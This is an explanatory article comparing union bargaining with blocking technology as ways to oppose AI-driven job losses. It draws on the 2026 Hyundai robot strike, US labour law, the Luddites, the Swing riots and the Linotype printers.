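# Union bargaining or blocking the technology: two ways to oppose job losses from AI

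## What are the two ways of opposing job losses from AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of the work that employers used to pay people for, and many workers fear job displacement, the loss of paid work because a machine or program takes over the tasks. Employers may lay workers off or simply stop hiring. Workers can oppose this in two broad ways. They can bargain by organising in a union, negotiating with the employer over how it uses the technology, and striking if the talks fail. Or they can try to block the technology altogether by wrecking it, refusing to work with it, or winning a contract or a law that forbids it.

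Workers at Hyundai Motor in South Korea chose to bargain in 2026. The carmaker plans to start bringing Atlas, a humanoid robot from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, into its factories in 2028. In June more than 86 percent of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. They struck for 60 hours in all. Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), though Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, gives Hyundai's own estimate as more than 1 trillion won. The tentative deal of August 25, which members still had to vote on, included a raise of 100,000 won a month and large bonuses. Hyundai also agreed to hire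 500 technical workers over two years and to consult the union as it introduces new technology, 권 and 황 (2026) reported in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*. Hyundai kept its robot plans. It is unclear how much of the dispute was about robots, since a columnist in The Asia Business Daily's *Will Hyundai Motor's Labor Union Be Able to Strike* thought it was still mainly about the size of the bonuses.

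Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts chose to block the technology. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, has a contract that prohibits fully automated technology in the ports, and employers can't avoid the ban by giving notice or paying severance. The union won this ban through bargaining, so the two approaches can overlap.

### One claim, or three

A common view in the labour movement is roughly that a union and, if necessary, a strike are the normal response when employers use automation to treat people badly, that this response works better than opposing the technology, and that the technology was never the real problem. Each of these three claims can be true or false independently of the others.

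1. Unions and strikes are the typical response to bad employment practices involving automation.
2. They work better than blocking the technology.
3. The proper target is the employer's conduct and not the machine.

The claim about what is typical can be tested by counting cases. It could be false, because most workers facing automation may neither bargain nor block but just put up with it. Testing the claim about what works requires comparing outcomes, since most organised workers might bargain and still win less than they would from a ban, where a ban is possible. The claim about the target is partly moral. Someone can agree that the employer is to blame and still think that blocking the technology is the best way to put pressure on the employer.

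Union federations and the institutes allied with them more or less hold all three views. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, puts stronger labour rights and wider collective bargaining at the top of its AI priorities and holds that "harmful AI is not inevitable". Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief of November 2026 produced with the federation's technology institute, argues that workers need "countervailing power" in a labour market already tilted against them. Celine McNicholas, the policy director of the Economic Policy Institute, makes the point about the target most sharply. She warned in a statement from the institute that too much attention to AI deployment, at the expense of older labour reforms, would suit exploitative employers. Roosevelt Institute's *Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy* (2024) states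 its thesis in its title. A 2018 conference paper from the Teamsters, the US truckers' union, says "They failed" of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

Unions have a stake in the answer, since they grow if bargaining is the remedy. They don't all want the same thing from AI. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, found that the building trades were already benefiting from the data centre boom while other unions looked for protection.

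Writers who defend the Luddites dispute the contrast between bargaining and blocking the technology. The historian Eric Hobsbawm and, more recently, the journalist Brian Merchant have argued that the machine-breakers were targeting particular employers, and attacked the machines because they could reach them. Some organisers have a different objection, that workplace bargaining is too narrow. Smith (2026), in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, interviewed two of them, JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine. Their movement has campaigned over pay and also over its members' employers working for the military and the immigration police, which union contracts seldom address.

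Some employers regard the decision as theirs. In British Columbia they have been "flat out refusing to bargain AI language", the union official Crystal Braunwarth told Phan Nay (2026) in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*. By her account, they say that nobody knows yet what AI is and that it moves too fast. Her own local, which represents film and theatre technicians, already has a contract that defines AI, which weakens their case for refusing.

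### How bargaining works

Collective bargaining is negotiation between one or more employers and a union acting for all the workers it represents. It starts with a list of demands. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), the Canadian Union of Public Employees, for instance, asks its local units to find out where AI is appearing at work, identify the risks and check which existing clauses deal with it. The two sides then meet to negotiate. In the United States, they must do so in good faith, but neither has to agree to anything or make a concession, according to *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*, a public outline from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for private-sector labour law.

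If the talks stall, the union can ask its members for a strike vote. The vote is primarily a threat, and its force depends on strike leverage, which is the loss a strike can impose on the employer and so the concessions it can win. Korean law requires mediation first, so the Hyundai union gained the right to strike only after a state mediation committee had suspended its efforts. In the US, once talks reach a real impasse, the employer may put its last offer into effect, and the workers must then accept it or strike.

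Usually the negotiators settle, the members vote on the result, and the two sides have a union contract. New systems arrive in the middle of a contract more often than at its end, so how the contract is enforced matters a good deal for technology. A worker or union that thinks the employer has broken a term files a grievance, which goes up through layers of management. If nobody settles it, it goes to labour arbitration, where a neutral person gives a binding ruling on whether the employer broke the contract. Most US unions give up the right to strike during the contract in return for this. The arbitrator relies on the written contract, so a union may have little to enforce if its contract has no technology clause (a term about how new technology may come in or what the employer may do with it).

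In some public services, arbitrators instead write the contract. Ontario's hospital workers are not allowed to strike, and a board sets the terms that the two sides can't agree on. In August 2026 such a board dealt with a contract renewal covering 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals. According to the Canadian HR Reporter, the union made a mild demand, to be notified whenever a hospital anticipated using AI, and the board turned it down because the existing article on technological change was already broad enough. The union didn't get its clause, but the board's finding that the old wording covers AI could be useful in a later grievance.

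### The duty to bargain over technology

Under US law, how much say a union has over new technology depends on whether the issue is a mandatory subject of bargaining, meaning one that falls under "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". In the 1958 Borg-Warner case, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining*, the Supreme Court ruled that either side may hold out to the point of impasse over a mandatory subject, but neither may do so over a permissive one, such as the union's internal affairs. An employer must give the union notice and a chance to bargain before changing a mandatory subject, as the orchestra musicians' organisation ICSOM (2012) explains in a guide for its members. The employer therefore has to negotiate but doesn't need the union's consent.

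Whether replacing people with AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining depends on whether it changes the "scope and direction" of the business. Under NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, an employer need not bargain over the decision to make such a change, which is at the core of its "entrepreneurial control". If an insurer's plan to replace its claims staff with software counted as such a change, the insurer would have to bargain only over the effects, such as severance or the order of layoffs. Swapping one group of workers for another to do the same work under similar conditions doesn't count, so the employer must bargain over that decision as well as its effects.

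Whether an employer must bargain over replacing workers with AI depends on which of two Supreme Court cases the replacement more closely resembles. In Fibreboard (1964), the Court required bargaining when a company replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor to save on labour costs. In First National Maintenance (1981), it did not require bargaining over a decision to close part of a business. *Securing Workers' Futures* (2024), a law review comment, argues that AI is the new subcontractor and that replacement by AI should therefore be a mandatory subject of bargaining. The analogy is good when the software makes the same claims decisions for less money, but much weaker when the company uses AI to sell something new. Real cases will often involve both. The law firm Felhaber notes that the National Labor Relations Board has not yet given a definitive ruling on layoffs caused by AI, and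 that unions have "very little leverage" when they can negotiate only the effects. Their leverage is low because the employer has already made the decision by then.

A union can also sign away its right to bargain. In December 2024 the board ruled that an employer may act alone only where the union has clearly and unmistakably waived bargaining on that issue (OnLabor, 2024). Under the looser test this replaced, an employer may act alone if the contract's wording covers the action, so a general clause reserving decisions to management can be enough, even if nobody had AI in mind when signing it. The board's chief prosecutor wants the looser test back, and in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, Carey (2026) listed the 2024 ruling among the precedents she is asking the board to revisit. She may well succeed, as Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*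 reported in August 2026 that the Senate had confirmed a third Republican member. State and local employees come under state law, and the Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank close to the Democrats, wants state legislators to declare AI a mandatory subject of bargaining.

American unions usually bargain with a single company, so a rival without a union can automate as it likes and undercut the firm that made promises. AI is also moving fastest where workers have the least power. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* cites Brookings researchers who call this pattern the "Great Mismatch". Sector-wide bargaining would set the same terms for all competitors in an industry. US employers can already bargain as a group if they and the union all agree, as the Hollywood studios do. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*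 recommends that Congress let states set up bargaining over AI across many employers.

Germany has a third arrangement alongside its unions, the works council, an elected body of employees with legal rights to be informed and consulted and, on some matters, to give or refuse consent. Employers need its consent for technical equipment that can monitor how employees behave or perform, which includes a lot of workplace software. The council's power comes from statute, and it can't call a strike. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses the example of Deutsche Telekom to argue that such rights steer companies towards AI that complements workers' skills. Deutsche Telekom is a single large company in a country with unusually strong protections, so the example shows little more than that this outcome is possible.

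### A ladder of demands

A union can make larger or smaller demands in any forum. Most of the examples here come from 2023 contracts that the Center for American Progress describes in *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs*.

- Notice: the employer must tell the union before a system arrives. The delivery company UPS has to do this well in advance for any change that meaningfully alters the work or reduces the number of workers.
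- Consultation: the employer must also discuss its plans. Film and television studios must meet the Writers Guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to go over their use of generative AI.
- Limits on use: the system comes in, but the employer may not do certain things with it. Studios can't require a writer to use a text generator, and UPS can't discipline a driver on tracking data alone unless the driver was dishonest.
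- Job guarantees: the employer promises a number of jobs, or promises the new work to existing staff. UPS did the latter. Hyundai's 500 hires are a guarantee of sorts.
- A share of the gain: workers get money when the machine replaces them or their labour. Las Vegas casino workers won $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job.
- A veto: nothing comes in unless the union agrees.

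The order is rough. Severance leaves the decision with the employer, and a worker close to retirement might still prefer it to a guarantee.

A union can use a veto over new technology either to block it or to bargain. In January 2026 the Hyundai union warned that "not a single robot" could enter a worksite without an agreement, in a statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). The Next Web (2026) described the demand as "a veto, not a briefing". A union that always uses its veto blocks the technology at that workplace as surely as a law would, while one that is willing to agree on terms is bargaining from a very strong position. By August the Hyundai union had tentatively settled for hires and consultation, which suggests that its demand for a veto was at least partly an opening bid, though nobody outside the talks can be sure.

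Bargaining over pay can also block a technology. When a studio uses a digital replica of an actor employed on the film, the actors' contract entitles the performer to pay for the days the same scenes would have taken in person. The studio then saves little on that actor's wages, so it has less reason to use the replica. Bargaining is therefore a method that a union can use to achieve the aim of blocking. The relevant comparison for the second claim is between workers who try to set terms for a technology and workers who try to keep it out, whether or not they act through a union.

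### Five measures

Comparing a contract with a ban requires asking the same questions about both. One is how many jobs workers keep compared with what would have happened otherwise, which is always partly a guess. This number can make a deal look better than it is, because an employer may protect the jobs of all its current workers and still shrink the workforce by not replacing those who leave. The people who lose are then the ones it never hires, and they have no vote on the contract. Another question is how much compensation workers displaced by the technology receive, and which of them receive it.

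Control over the work is separate from jobs and pay, because workers can keep both and still find that software sets their pace and reports on them. How long the gains last is also a separate matter. A contract runs for a few years, after which all its terms are open to renegotiation. A law lasts until a legislature changes it, and a broken machine stays broken until the owner buys another.

The last measure, and the easiest to leave out, is who ends up worse off. An employer can pay for a good settlement out of profits, but it can also raise prices or hire fewer people. Strikers lose wages while they are out. A ban can leave everyone who would have gained from cheaper goods or safer work slightly worse off, and few of them will know it.

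## Was machine-breaking an alternative to union bargaining or an early form of it?

The Luddites are the usual example of workers who tried to stop a technology by force. Between 1811 and 1816 they ran, in effect, three campaigns in three parts of England, against different machines and for different reasons. Only some of them wanted to get rid of the machines. They signed their threats with the name of Ned Ludd, a Leicester worker who had supposedly smashed stocking frames in 1779.

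### Three campaigns

In the Midlands, merchants called hosiers ran the stocking-knitting trade. They mostly rented knitting frames to workers in the villages around Nottingham and paid them by the piece. Knitters had used the frame for about two hundred years and did not object to the frame itself. They complained of low piece rates, payment in goods instead of cash, the hiring of workers who had served no apprenticeship, and the use of extra-wide frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from a larger piece of cloth and sewn together.

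According to Griffin's survey of English machine-breaking, *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the first raiders disabled knitting frames without breaking them. At the village of Arnold, in February and early March 1811, they removed the jack-wires, small parts that a frame can't work without, and left them in local churches as security until the hosiers agreed to terms. The hosiers didn't agree, and on March 11 a crowd of knitters gathered in Nottingham to complain. Magistrates dispersed the crowd, and that night some of the knitters smashed about 60 frames at Arnold. Two weeks later a public meeting condemned the attacks but resolved to put piece rates back up. Apart from a few more attacks, the district was calm until the autumn.

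Trade then got worse, and hosiers brought in more wide frames, which let them replace men with lower-paid women. On November 10 a band attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. The defenders shot one attacker dead, but the others got in, destroyed all the wide frames and left the standard ones alone. Across the Midlands, the Luddites destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 frames in at least 100 separate attacks, according to *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005).

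The Yorkshire Luddites were croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by shearing its surface level by hand. They wanted to get rid of the shearing frame, which did their job mechanically. They started near Huddersfield in February 1812 and reached Leeds in late March. Within a fortnight they had wrecked most of the frames, or frightened the owners into disabling them, except in the largest mills. On April 9 about 300 men broke into a mill at Horbury and destroyed its frames and cloth. Three nights later a military guard repelled an attack on William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds and killed two of the attackers. Croppers then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall, and the movement turned to raiding for guns.

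In Lancashire and neighbouring Cheshire, crowds attacked power looms, and the attacks overlapped with food riots and radical politics. A crowd that had rioted over food in Macclesfield then broke the looms at a steam-powered factory in Edgeley. Horn writes that the defenders of a steam-loom factory in Middleton killed five people and wounded eighteen before a crowd of coal miners returned to finish the attack. Power looms did not threaten miners' jobs, so the miners must have come out of solidarity or for reasons of their own. Griffin counts relatively little actual machine-breaking in Lancashire.

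The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's army in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. In 1812, Parliament passed the Frame-Breaking Act, which raised the maximum penalty from fourteen years' transportation (exile to a penal colony) to death. The authorities hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813. Smaller waves of frame-breaking in the Midlands continued until early 1817.

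### When unions were illegal

The Luddites had few lawful ways to bargain. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to join together to raise their wages or shorten their hours, and Parliament did not repeal them until 1824. Horn agrees with historians who think these laws were mainly meant to help employers replace customary ways of working with their own discipline. He counts more than 60 acts passed between 1793 and 1820 against collective action by workers.

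An older method was to ask the authorities for protection. A law of 1563 let magistrates fix wages, and other laws restricted some trades to people who had served an apprenticeship. Parliament repealed the apprenticeship rules in the woollen trades in 1809 and most of the rest by 1814. Cotton weavers sent petitions, one supposedly with more than 130,000 signatures, and got almost nothing from a parliamentary committee in 1808. When they held mass meetings in Manchester, soldiers shot two of them dead. A two-week strike won them a 20 percent pay rise, but employers cut wages again when trade slackened in late 1810.

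Some unions existed even though they were illegal. Wiltshire cloth workers had a short-lived one called the Brief Institution, and in 1814 Nottingham knitters were on strike against a hosiery firm. But an illegal union couldn't hold an employer to a contract. Nottingham hosiers agreed to raise rates more than once, but some didn't pay the higher rates, and the frame-breaking started again. A modern union would take that kind of breach to labour arbitration.

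### Hobsbawm's "collective bargaining by riot"

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that much machine-breaking was ordinary industrial conflict, not the blind and pointless fight against progress that historians had long described. He distinguished two kinds. In the first, workers had nothing against the machine itself and destroyed it to put pressure on its owner over wages, just as they might destroy his cloth or burn his hayricks. He called this "collective bargaining by riot". In the second, workers attacked labour-saving machines because the machines threatened their jobs.

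His examples of bargaining by riot go back a century before the Luddites. Weavers at Melksham in 1738 cut the work out of the looms of a Mr Coulthurst because he had lowered his rates. In the 1740s miners in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery in riots that won them a sizeable rise. They smashed machines again in 1765 and won the freedom to change employers when their yearly contracts ended. Deep mining depended on pit-head machinery, so the miners can hardly have wanted it gone for good. In the West Country, the weavers' riots of 1726 and 1727 ended in a collective agreement, approved by Parliament, that gave the men most of what they wanted, though they had to apologise for the riots.

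Hobsbawm gives a practical explanation for why workers wrecked property instead of striking. Knitters and weavers were scattered over many villages and often worked at home, where nobody could see who was still working. They were badly paid and had no strike fund, so some strikers would soon go back to work, or others would take their place. A broken frame produced nothing, however many people were willing to use it. Employers were also fairly small and local, and losing equipment hurt them.

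Who owned the frames also mattered. Hobsbawm quotes an 1814 letter from the town clerk of Nottingham about the strike against the firm of J. and George Ray. Most of the men who worked for the Rays owned their frames, so the firm was vulnerable to a strike. Most other hosiers rented out the frames and so had "entire control of their workmen", and the clerk thought destroying the frames was probably the best way to coerce those firms. Wrecking therefore gave leverage to workers who couldn't get it by stopping work. It suited a sudden dispute over a wage cut better than steady pressure, such as limiting who could enter a trade year after year.

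Hobsbawm argued that even workers who attacked labour-saving machines did so selectively. Lancashire crowds in the late 1770s spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Printers accepted power presses after 1815 with little trouble but much later fought over mechanical typesetting, which threatened to downgrade them. Around 1800, West Country weavers were organising against an influx of extra workers, while the shearmen, who did the same work as the Yorkshire croppers, organised against machines. Hobsbawm thought both groups wanted to control the labour market.

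### Objections to Hobsbawm

The Midlands attacks of 1811 and 1812 were about both the price of labour and keeping out a particular machine, so Hobsbawm's two kinds of wrecking are hard to separate in them. Griffin describes the wide frames as new, and the raiders at Bulwell singled them out, so Hobsbawm went too far when he wrote that the attacks were not directed against new machinery at all. Elsewhere in the district, knitters also broke standard frames that were running at reduced wages or were worked by women.

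He also presented wrecking as a technique of workers who hardly had unions yet. But the Wiltshire shearmen of 1802 had a union, the Brief Institution, and in the same dispute they went on strike and burned mills and farm property. That weakens the idea that they rioted because they lacked a union, but if anything it strengthens the broader claim that wrecking was part of union bargaining, since the same workers used both at once. What happened in the villages is evidence against that claim. Griffin cites the historian Matthew Roberts, who found that trade unionism and appeals to the law were central to the frame-breaking in Nottingham but not in the Nottinghamshire countryside.

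The knitters' demands to keep out unapprenticed workers and the cheap labour of women protected people already in the jobs, partly at the expense of those who would have done the work for less.

On balance, Hobsbawm's phrase fits the Midlands knitters well, because they held machines hostage, stated terms, and largely stopped breaking machines for a while when rates went up. It fits the Yorkshire croppers badly, because they were trying to block the shearing frame and no change in wages would have satisfied them for long. Neither group had lawful union bargaining as a realistic alternative.

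### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers in the south and east of England attacked machinery on a much larger scale in 1830. They threshed grain by hand through the winter, beating it loose from the husks with a flail. There was little other farm work in those months, and threshing brought in up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine let one worker do the job of about five, and farmers could staff it largely with women and boys.

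The attacks began in August 1830 in the Elham Valley in Kent. A gang of about two dozen men warned farmers to stop using their machines and destroyed only the machines of those who didn't. A court gave the Elham men four days in gaol, though it could have transported them for seven years. Labourers elsewhere took the light sentence as a sign that the men had been right. Threatening letters signed "Swing" gave the movement its name. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. The rioters also wanted higher wages, more generous poor relief and lower tithes, and some of them asked to be paid for the work of breaking the machines.

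The harvest of 1830 was poor and there was news of revolutions in France and Belgium, so threshing machines may have been a minor cause of that year's riots. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested this with data on 9,674 parishes. Nobody had listed the machines at the time, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published from 1800 to July 1830, and found 549 advertisements that placed machines in 466 parishes. Some offered farms for sale or lease with a machine included, and in others manufacturers listed their customers. Caprettini and Voth added machines recorded in a series of official farm surveys and compared the combined data with records of riots.

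The probability of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes where the machines had spread and 13.6 percent elsewhere. This comparison alone doesn't prove that machines caused riots, because something else about a parish may have led to both. Farmers may also have avoided buying machines where they expected riots, in which case the comparison would understate the effect.

Caprettini and Voth dealt with this by using soil type as an instrument, meaning something that affects how many machines a parish has but has no other connection to rioting. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes on light soil were therefore more likely to get machines, for a reason unrelated to how angry their labourers were. These parishes also rioted more, so the machines are the likely cause. Parishes with only heavy soil had half as many recorded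 machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and fewer than half as many riots.

The size of the effect is less certain. By this method, one extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, while the ordinary regression gives fewer than 0.4. Part of the gap comes from missing data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in the advertisements. If the sources recorded only about one machine in nine, the larger estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine. This calculation is rough, but the lower figure is more plausible because 86 percent of parishes had no riot.

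The method assumes that soil affected riots only through machines, which no statistical test can fully establish. Labourers in wheat parishes, for instance, might have depended more on winter threshing and so have been worse off in a bad year with or without machines. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with heavy and light soil were alike in poor relief, population density and earlier unrest. This supports the assumption but can't rule out a difference that mattered only in the slump of 1830. Their count also combines arson and wage protests with machine-breaking. It can show that machines made labourers riot, but not whether the rioters wanted the machines gone or wanted better pay, which is the distinction Hobsbawm drew.

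About three quarters of the parishes with threshing machines had no recorded riot, which also seems to count against the claim that workers typically organise when machines threaten them. Some labourers in these parishes probably left, since the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where other jobs were within reach. Caprettini and Voth call this result suggestive because it rests on the ordinary regression without the soil method. Many other labourers presumably put up with the machines, at least for a time. In West Sussex, rioters attacked threshing machines almost 40 years after the first one arrived in the county.

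### Did wrecking work?

The Teamsters say the Luddites failed, which is about right for Yorkshire and Lancashire. The croppers drove out shearing frames only briefly, and the attacks had little effect on the most heavily mechanised mills. In the Midlands, the knitters won higher rates and a halt to cut-ups, but neither lasted.

The Wiltshire shearmen did better. After their attacks of 1802, all but the most determined employers went without shearing frames and gig mills (machines that raised the surface of the cloth before shearing). In an 1816 petition cited by Hobsbawm, the petitioners complained that the number of these machines in Trowbridge, which had none during the war, was now "Increasing Every Day". The delay of about a dozen years was a good part of a working life. But the wartime economy may have contributed to it, and the West Country was meanwhile losing the woollen trade to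 Yorkshire. Workers who keep a machine out of their own district can't stop competitors elsewhere from using it, though nobody has shown how much the lack of machines hastened that loss.

Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers of 1830 were the most successful machine-breakers, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". Horn says the machines were absent from most of southern England for at least a generation. Griffin, who is more cautious, says they were back in general use in many districts from about 1840. Even ten extra winters of threshing by hand would have been worth a great deal to families who relied on it for up to half their winter income.

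It is less clear that the riots were the reason. Many farmers were not attached to the machines. At Hindon in Wiltshire, some left their machines out for the crowd to destroy. Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for public order, had to rebuke magistrates because so many were advising farmers to give up threshing machines. William Cobbett, a radical journalist who had defended machinery in 1816, was arguing by 1831 that threshing machines were hardly profitable. But farmers who repaired or replaced their machines after 1830 often suffered arson, so the threat was still real for some years. Hobsbawm admitted he couldn't say how much of the success was due to the labourers and how much to employers' own dislike of the machines.

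A good test of whether machine-breaking worked would compare later adoption of machines in districts that rioted with adoption in similar districts that didn't. An early version of the Swing study, a working paper by Caprettini and Voth (2017), seemed to provide one. Its abstract reported that in areas affected by the riots "technology adoption and patenting rates slowed down for decades thereafter". This would have been the strongest evidence available. But the sentence is missing from the abstract of a December 2019 draft, and the main text of the article published in 2020 reports no result on adoption or patenting after the riots. Caprettini and Voth may have dropped the finding for lack of space, since the journal specialises in short papers, or because it didn't hold up. Either way, it should carry little weight, and the case for a lasting effect rests on what historians have gathered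 from local records.

The wage gains were short-lived. By December 4, 1830, weeks after the riots in their district, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex were marching to the magistrates to complain that their parish had broken its agreement. Some landowners started renting small plots to labourers, and that practice lasted longer.

The courts punished the rioters severely. Caprettini and Voth report 252 death sentences. Griffin reports 227 from the special courts in five counties, and the larger number probably includes other courts. The authorities carried out 19 of the death sentences, sent 505 people to the penal colony of Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania, and imprisoned 644. If the riots did keep the machines away, every labourer who threshed by hand gained a little, while a much smaller number of families permanently lost a father or a son.

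### What happened in France

Machine-breaking seems to have delayed new technology for longer where the state couldn't protect the machines' owners. Horn concludes this from comparing England with France, where the worst attacks came in 1789, during the Revolution. On the day the Bastille fell, woollen workers from Darnétal forced their way into Rouen's manufacturing suburbs and destroyed spinning machines built on English models. By the end of autumn, crowds in the region had wrecked more than 700 spinning jennies. In September a crowd at Troyes murdered the mayor, Claude Huez, after placards had accused him of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, although this put at least 800 people out of work.

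Manufacturers in Troyes then dropped their plans to buy machines and moved into linen, which they could make without them. Substantial investment in machinery there resumed only about ten years later, under Napoleon. In England, by contrast, after crowds in Lancashire had twice destroyed his spinning jennies, the inventor James Hargreaves moved to Nottinghamshire, a county already notorious for frame-breaking, and set up again. Horn argues that English owners persisted because they could count on troops and courts, whereas French owners feared that an attack on a workshop might turn into a revolution.

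Other historians of France, among them Charles Ballot, have concluded that workers' hostility was no serious obstacle to machines. Its effect is hard to isolate, because revolution and war also disrupted trade and left manufacturers short of raw materials and skilled workers, but it is fairly plain in the case of Jacques Sauvade. He spent six years developing machinery to make forks and other metal goods at Saint-Étienne, and in September 1789 a crowd of fork-makers took it apart and burned his workshop. He eventually moved his fork-making to Mirecourt, in eastern France, where the metalworkers were willing to use machines. The trade did well there far into the nineteenth century but died out in Saint-Étienne.

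## What have unions usually done when new machines arrived?

After Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, British workers could form unions openly. Over the rest of the century, the unions mostly stopped trying to keep machines out and argued instead about who would run them and for what pay. In *Industrial Democracy* (1897), Sidney and Beatrice Webb advised hand workers not to accept lower rates to compete with a machine. They warned that the machine would keep improving, so hand workers would have to keep cutting their rates, and their work would get worse until few customers wanted it.

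American union leaders also thought resistance was hopeless. D. A. Hayes, president of the Glass Bottle Blowers, said in 1905 that English workers had fought labour-saving inventions "always to their own disaster". He overstated this, since the Wiltshire shearmen and the farm labourers of 1830 probably delayed the machines by some years. But the economist George Barnett wrote in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926), a study of several American trades as new machines arrived, that nearly all union officials agreed with Hayes. The members didn't always agree, and two of the unions Barnett studied tried to stop a machine anyway.

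### How often unions resisted

Outright union resistance to new technology was rare, at least in Britain in the early 1980s. *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation* (Dowrick and Spencer, 1994) summarises the best count, a British government-backed survey of workplaces in 1984. The survey covered union representatives at 775 plants. Six percent of them were strongly resistant to technical change, 27 percent were slightly resistant, and the other two thirds were slightly or strongly in favour.

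A union can favour a machine without negotiating over it, so the survey's two thirds in favour don't show that bargaining was typical. In *The impact of collective bargaining on management*, Slichter, Healy and Livernash (1960) separated five union policies: willing acceptance, encouragement, adjustment, competition and opposition. Adjustment means accepting the machine while trying to control how the employer uses it, and competition means working more cheaply to keep up with it. Only adjustment is clearly bargaining over the technology, and many of the unions in favour may have accepted the machines without bargaining.

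A survey of union representatives also leaves out every workplace without a representative. Even in the trades Barnett studied, some workers had no real policy to record. The stone planer displaced marble-cutters as well as stonecutters, but the marble-cutters were few and poorly organised, and never settled on a policy. The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff, whom Dowrick and Spencer quote, argued that unions which succeed in blocking technology "go out of business". If they are right, a survey of surviving unions will find too few that blocked it.

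### When a union has reason to resist

Dowrick and Spencer worked out when a labour-saving machine would leave a union worse off. The answer depends largely on the elasticity of demand for labour, which is how much more work an employer wants done when the work gets cheaper.

Suppose a new machine lets each worker at a firm do 1 percent more work for the same wage. A unit of work then costs the firm about 1 percent less. If the elasticity of the firm's demand for work is *ε*, it now wants about *ε* percent more work done. But each worker already does 1 percent more, so the number of workers changes by about *ε* − 1 percent. Employment grows if *ε* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent increase in work per worker eliminates roughly 5 percent of the jobs.

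A single firm in a competitive market may well have an elasticity above 1, because it can cut its prices and take customers from its rivals. A whole industry can't do that, and six of the eight industry-level estimates that Dowrick and Spencer cite were below 0.5. A union at one firm may therefore gain from a machine that would reduce an industry-wide union's membership. Dowrick and Spencer expect opposition mainly from industry and craft unions, from unions in industries with little competition, and from unions that care more about jobs than pay.

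Higher pay can make up for lost jobs, but employers and unions often can't commit in advance to what wages will be once the machine is running. The model also leaves out the pace of work and control over it, which unions often care about. Still, it suggests a problem for people who want sector-wide bargaining over AI, because a union that covers a whole industry can stop firms from undercutting each other but also has more reason to oppose the technology.

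### Printers and the Linotype

Compositors had set type by hand for about four hundred years when the Linotype let an operator set it from a keyboard. One operator could set as much in an hour as four hand compositors.

In 1888, when the United States and Canada had fewer than 100 typesetting machines, the International Typographical Union's convention voted to recognise them and to seek jobs for union members as operators, at the same pay as hand compositors. The next year the union ruled that only trained printers could run them. Local unions then agreed with employers on lower pay, called "learners' scales", for the weeks of training, and several of the larger locals bought or rented machines for members to practise on. Until 1903 the union kept apprentices almost entirely off the machines, to save the jobs for men who had lost their hand work.

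The machine spread quickly. Its makers built 69 in 1891 and 1,076 in 1895, and about 7,500 were running by the start of 1904. Barnett estimated that doing the same work by hand would have taken 36,000 compositors. He started with four per machine, or 30,000, raised that to 45,000 because many offices ran two or three shifts, and then lowered it because operators worked a shorter day.

Far fewer printers lost their jobs. In 15 New York offices, 293 machines reduced the number of printers from 1,512 to 968, a loss of fewer than two jobs per machine. The loss was this small mainly because many hand compositors became machine operators. Cheaper typesetting also led publishers to print bigger newspapers, and after 1897 the extra work more than made up for the labour saved. The men who lost work were mostly older compositors who couldn't work the machines fast enough. Some moved to small towns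 that still set type by hand, and others left the trade. A depression in the same years makes it hard to say how much of the unemployment was due to the Linotype.

The printers who stayed did well. Operators in the big cities earned about 20 percent more per hour in 1904 than hand compositors had in 1891, and their working day fell from about ten hours to eight. Newspaper publishers hardly objected to the shorter day, because they mainly needed a lot of typesetting in the last hours before going to press.

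Samuel Gompers, the head of the American Federation of Labor, credited the union, as did the economist John Commons, who argued that without it employers would have replaced printers with girls trained for three months. Barnett disagreed, pointing out that non-union offices could hire anyone and still chose printers, as did employers abroad. In several American cities, employers tried unskilled operators and gave up. The machine's output depended on the operator's skill, and an operator used nearly everything a compositor knew except where the letters lay in the case.

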